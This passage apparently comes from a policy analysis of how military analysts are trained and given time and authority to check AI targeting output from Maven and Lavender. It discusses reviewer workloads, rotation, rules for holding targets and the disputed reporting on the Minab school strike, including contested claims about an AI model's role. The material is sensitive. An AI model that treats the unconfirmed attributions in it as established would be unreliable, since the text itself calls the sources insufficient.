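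Frequent moves make all this harder to sustain. If postings last two years, a cell of 20 analysts receives about ten newcomers a year, or one every five weeks. An annual course would leave some of them waiting months for a place. If each newcomer needed three months to qualify, about two or three of the 20 would be under supervision at any time, and others would spend part of their shifts rechecking the newcomers' work. Image analysts could easily move on before they become really proficient, as Hawley found Patriot soldiers did.

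Longer postings would help, though services move people for other reasons, such as promotion and family life. An easier measure is to keep a few experienced civilians or long-serving specialists in each cell to run the tests and maintain the record of the detector's mistakes. Otherwise, the unit loses much of what it has learned about the tool when people move on.

Reservists have even less time, and more of them are getting Maven as the Pentagon extends it to the National Guard Bureau. Someone who trains one weekend a month has about six days of duty between updates on a 90-day cycle. A half-day retest after each update would take a twelfth of that time, which also has to cover practice in the rest of the job. Reserve units might do better to qualify a few people properly than to give everyone a short course.

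### When people lack the time or authority to check

Critics argue that training does little for people who have no real chance to use it. At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Washington on 16 September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports her argument that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether one person supervising several systems could catch a mistake in time.

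This was testimony, not a measurement of how operators perform, but arithmetic supports the point about time. If a detector sends 100 boxes an hour to two analysts who each take 72 seconds per box, they can just keep up. If a good course teaches them to spend two minutes on each box, they can check 60 an hour, and after an eight-hour shift 320 boxes are waiting. The commander can add analysts, accept fewer detections or let some through unchecked, which would cancel much of the benefit of the course.

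Terrill reports that, according to officials, the US military used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every three minutes. Many staffs shared the work, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent checking a target. To measure that, the Pentagon would have to record when each person opened an image, what else they looked at and when they approved the target.

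Talbert thinks problems can arise before anyone checks the software's output. If the software shows a commander only one "best" target, the commander does not see other targets or other explanations of the same evidence. Teaching the commander to be sceptical of the target shown will not reveal the ones left out. Talbert calls this the "triage trap" and wants doctrine to specify when a system must show alternatives or indicate uncertainty.

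An exercise that Talbert took part in shows why analysts also need access to the original evidence. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. It then gave that camera's footage a lower priority. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. Besides skill, the analyst needed a second sensor, stored video and permission to spend time on footage the software had ranked low.

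Talbert suggests several ways to protect that kind of checking. Where there are enough people, one person should find a target and another should authorise the attack. Analysts should record a judgement before they see the system's confidence score. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and whoever authorises a strike should state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. These proposals come from experience and have not been tested, and Talbert accepts that some would be impractical when a missile is seconds away. Rushed staff might also paste the same justification into every file.

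An analyst also needs the authority to object to a target. Talbert argues that no screen design can protect analysts' judgement if their service punishes them for exercising it. A unit's written rules can allow an analyst to hold any target that is not an immediate threat. Only a named officer could overrule the hold, and the officer would have to give a reason. The unit can then count how often analysts hold targets and how often they are overruled. If analysts never hold a target, the detector may be excellent, or they may have learned that objecting harms their careers. Hidden test images would help show which explanation is right.

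The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't justify spending less on training. Extra time does little to help analysts who cannot recognise a launcher or don't know where their detector fails. It would be sensible to measure how many images a qualified analyst can check properly in an hour, and then limit the number of detections to what the analysts on shift can handle.

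### Lavender

The dispute over Israel's Lavender software is partly about how much time its operators had. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the 20-second claim was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Talbert describes the reporting as politically contested.

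The two accounts would call for different remedies. If reviewers checked only whether a target was a man, they could never tell when the software had wrongly marked a man. They would need more time and a check that could reveal this mistake.

Better reviewers would have helped less if the commanders' choice of confidence threshold mattered more. Küsters and Conradie cite the law professor Jessica Dorsey for an estimate that only about 90 percent of the targets Israel's AI identified were legitimate. As an illustration, if a list of 1,000 names contains 100 wrong ones and reviewers catch half of them, 50 remain. If a commander lowers the threshold and the list grows to 2,000 names with 400 wrong ones, the same reviewers leave 200. Commanders therefore need to see such figures before setting the threshold, and the army needs enough reviewers for the longer list.

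### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Iranian media reported 175 deaths, most of them children. No official investigation appears to have published a finding that AI selected the school or that an operator accepted a wrong AI label.

Küsters and Conradie write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Anthropic's language model Claude identified the school as a target while working within Maven. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is "far more worrying". These sources are not enough to establish what the software did.

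The training needed depends on the cause. If a detector had mislabelled the building, analysts would need practice with that kind of mistake. If the building came from an old target list, someone should have checked how recent the information was, and practice with a detector would have made little difference. An investigation would help instructors most if it established what each person saw on the screen, how long they had, what other evidence they could open and whether anyone objected.
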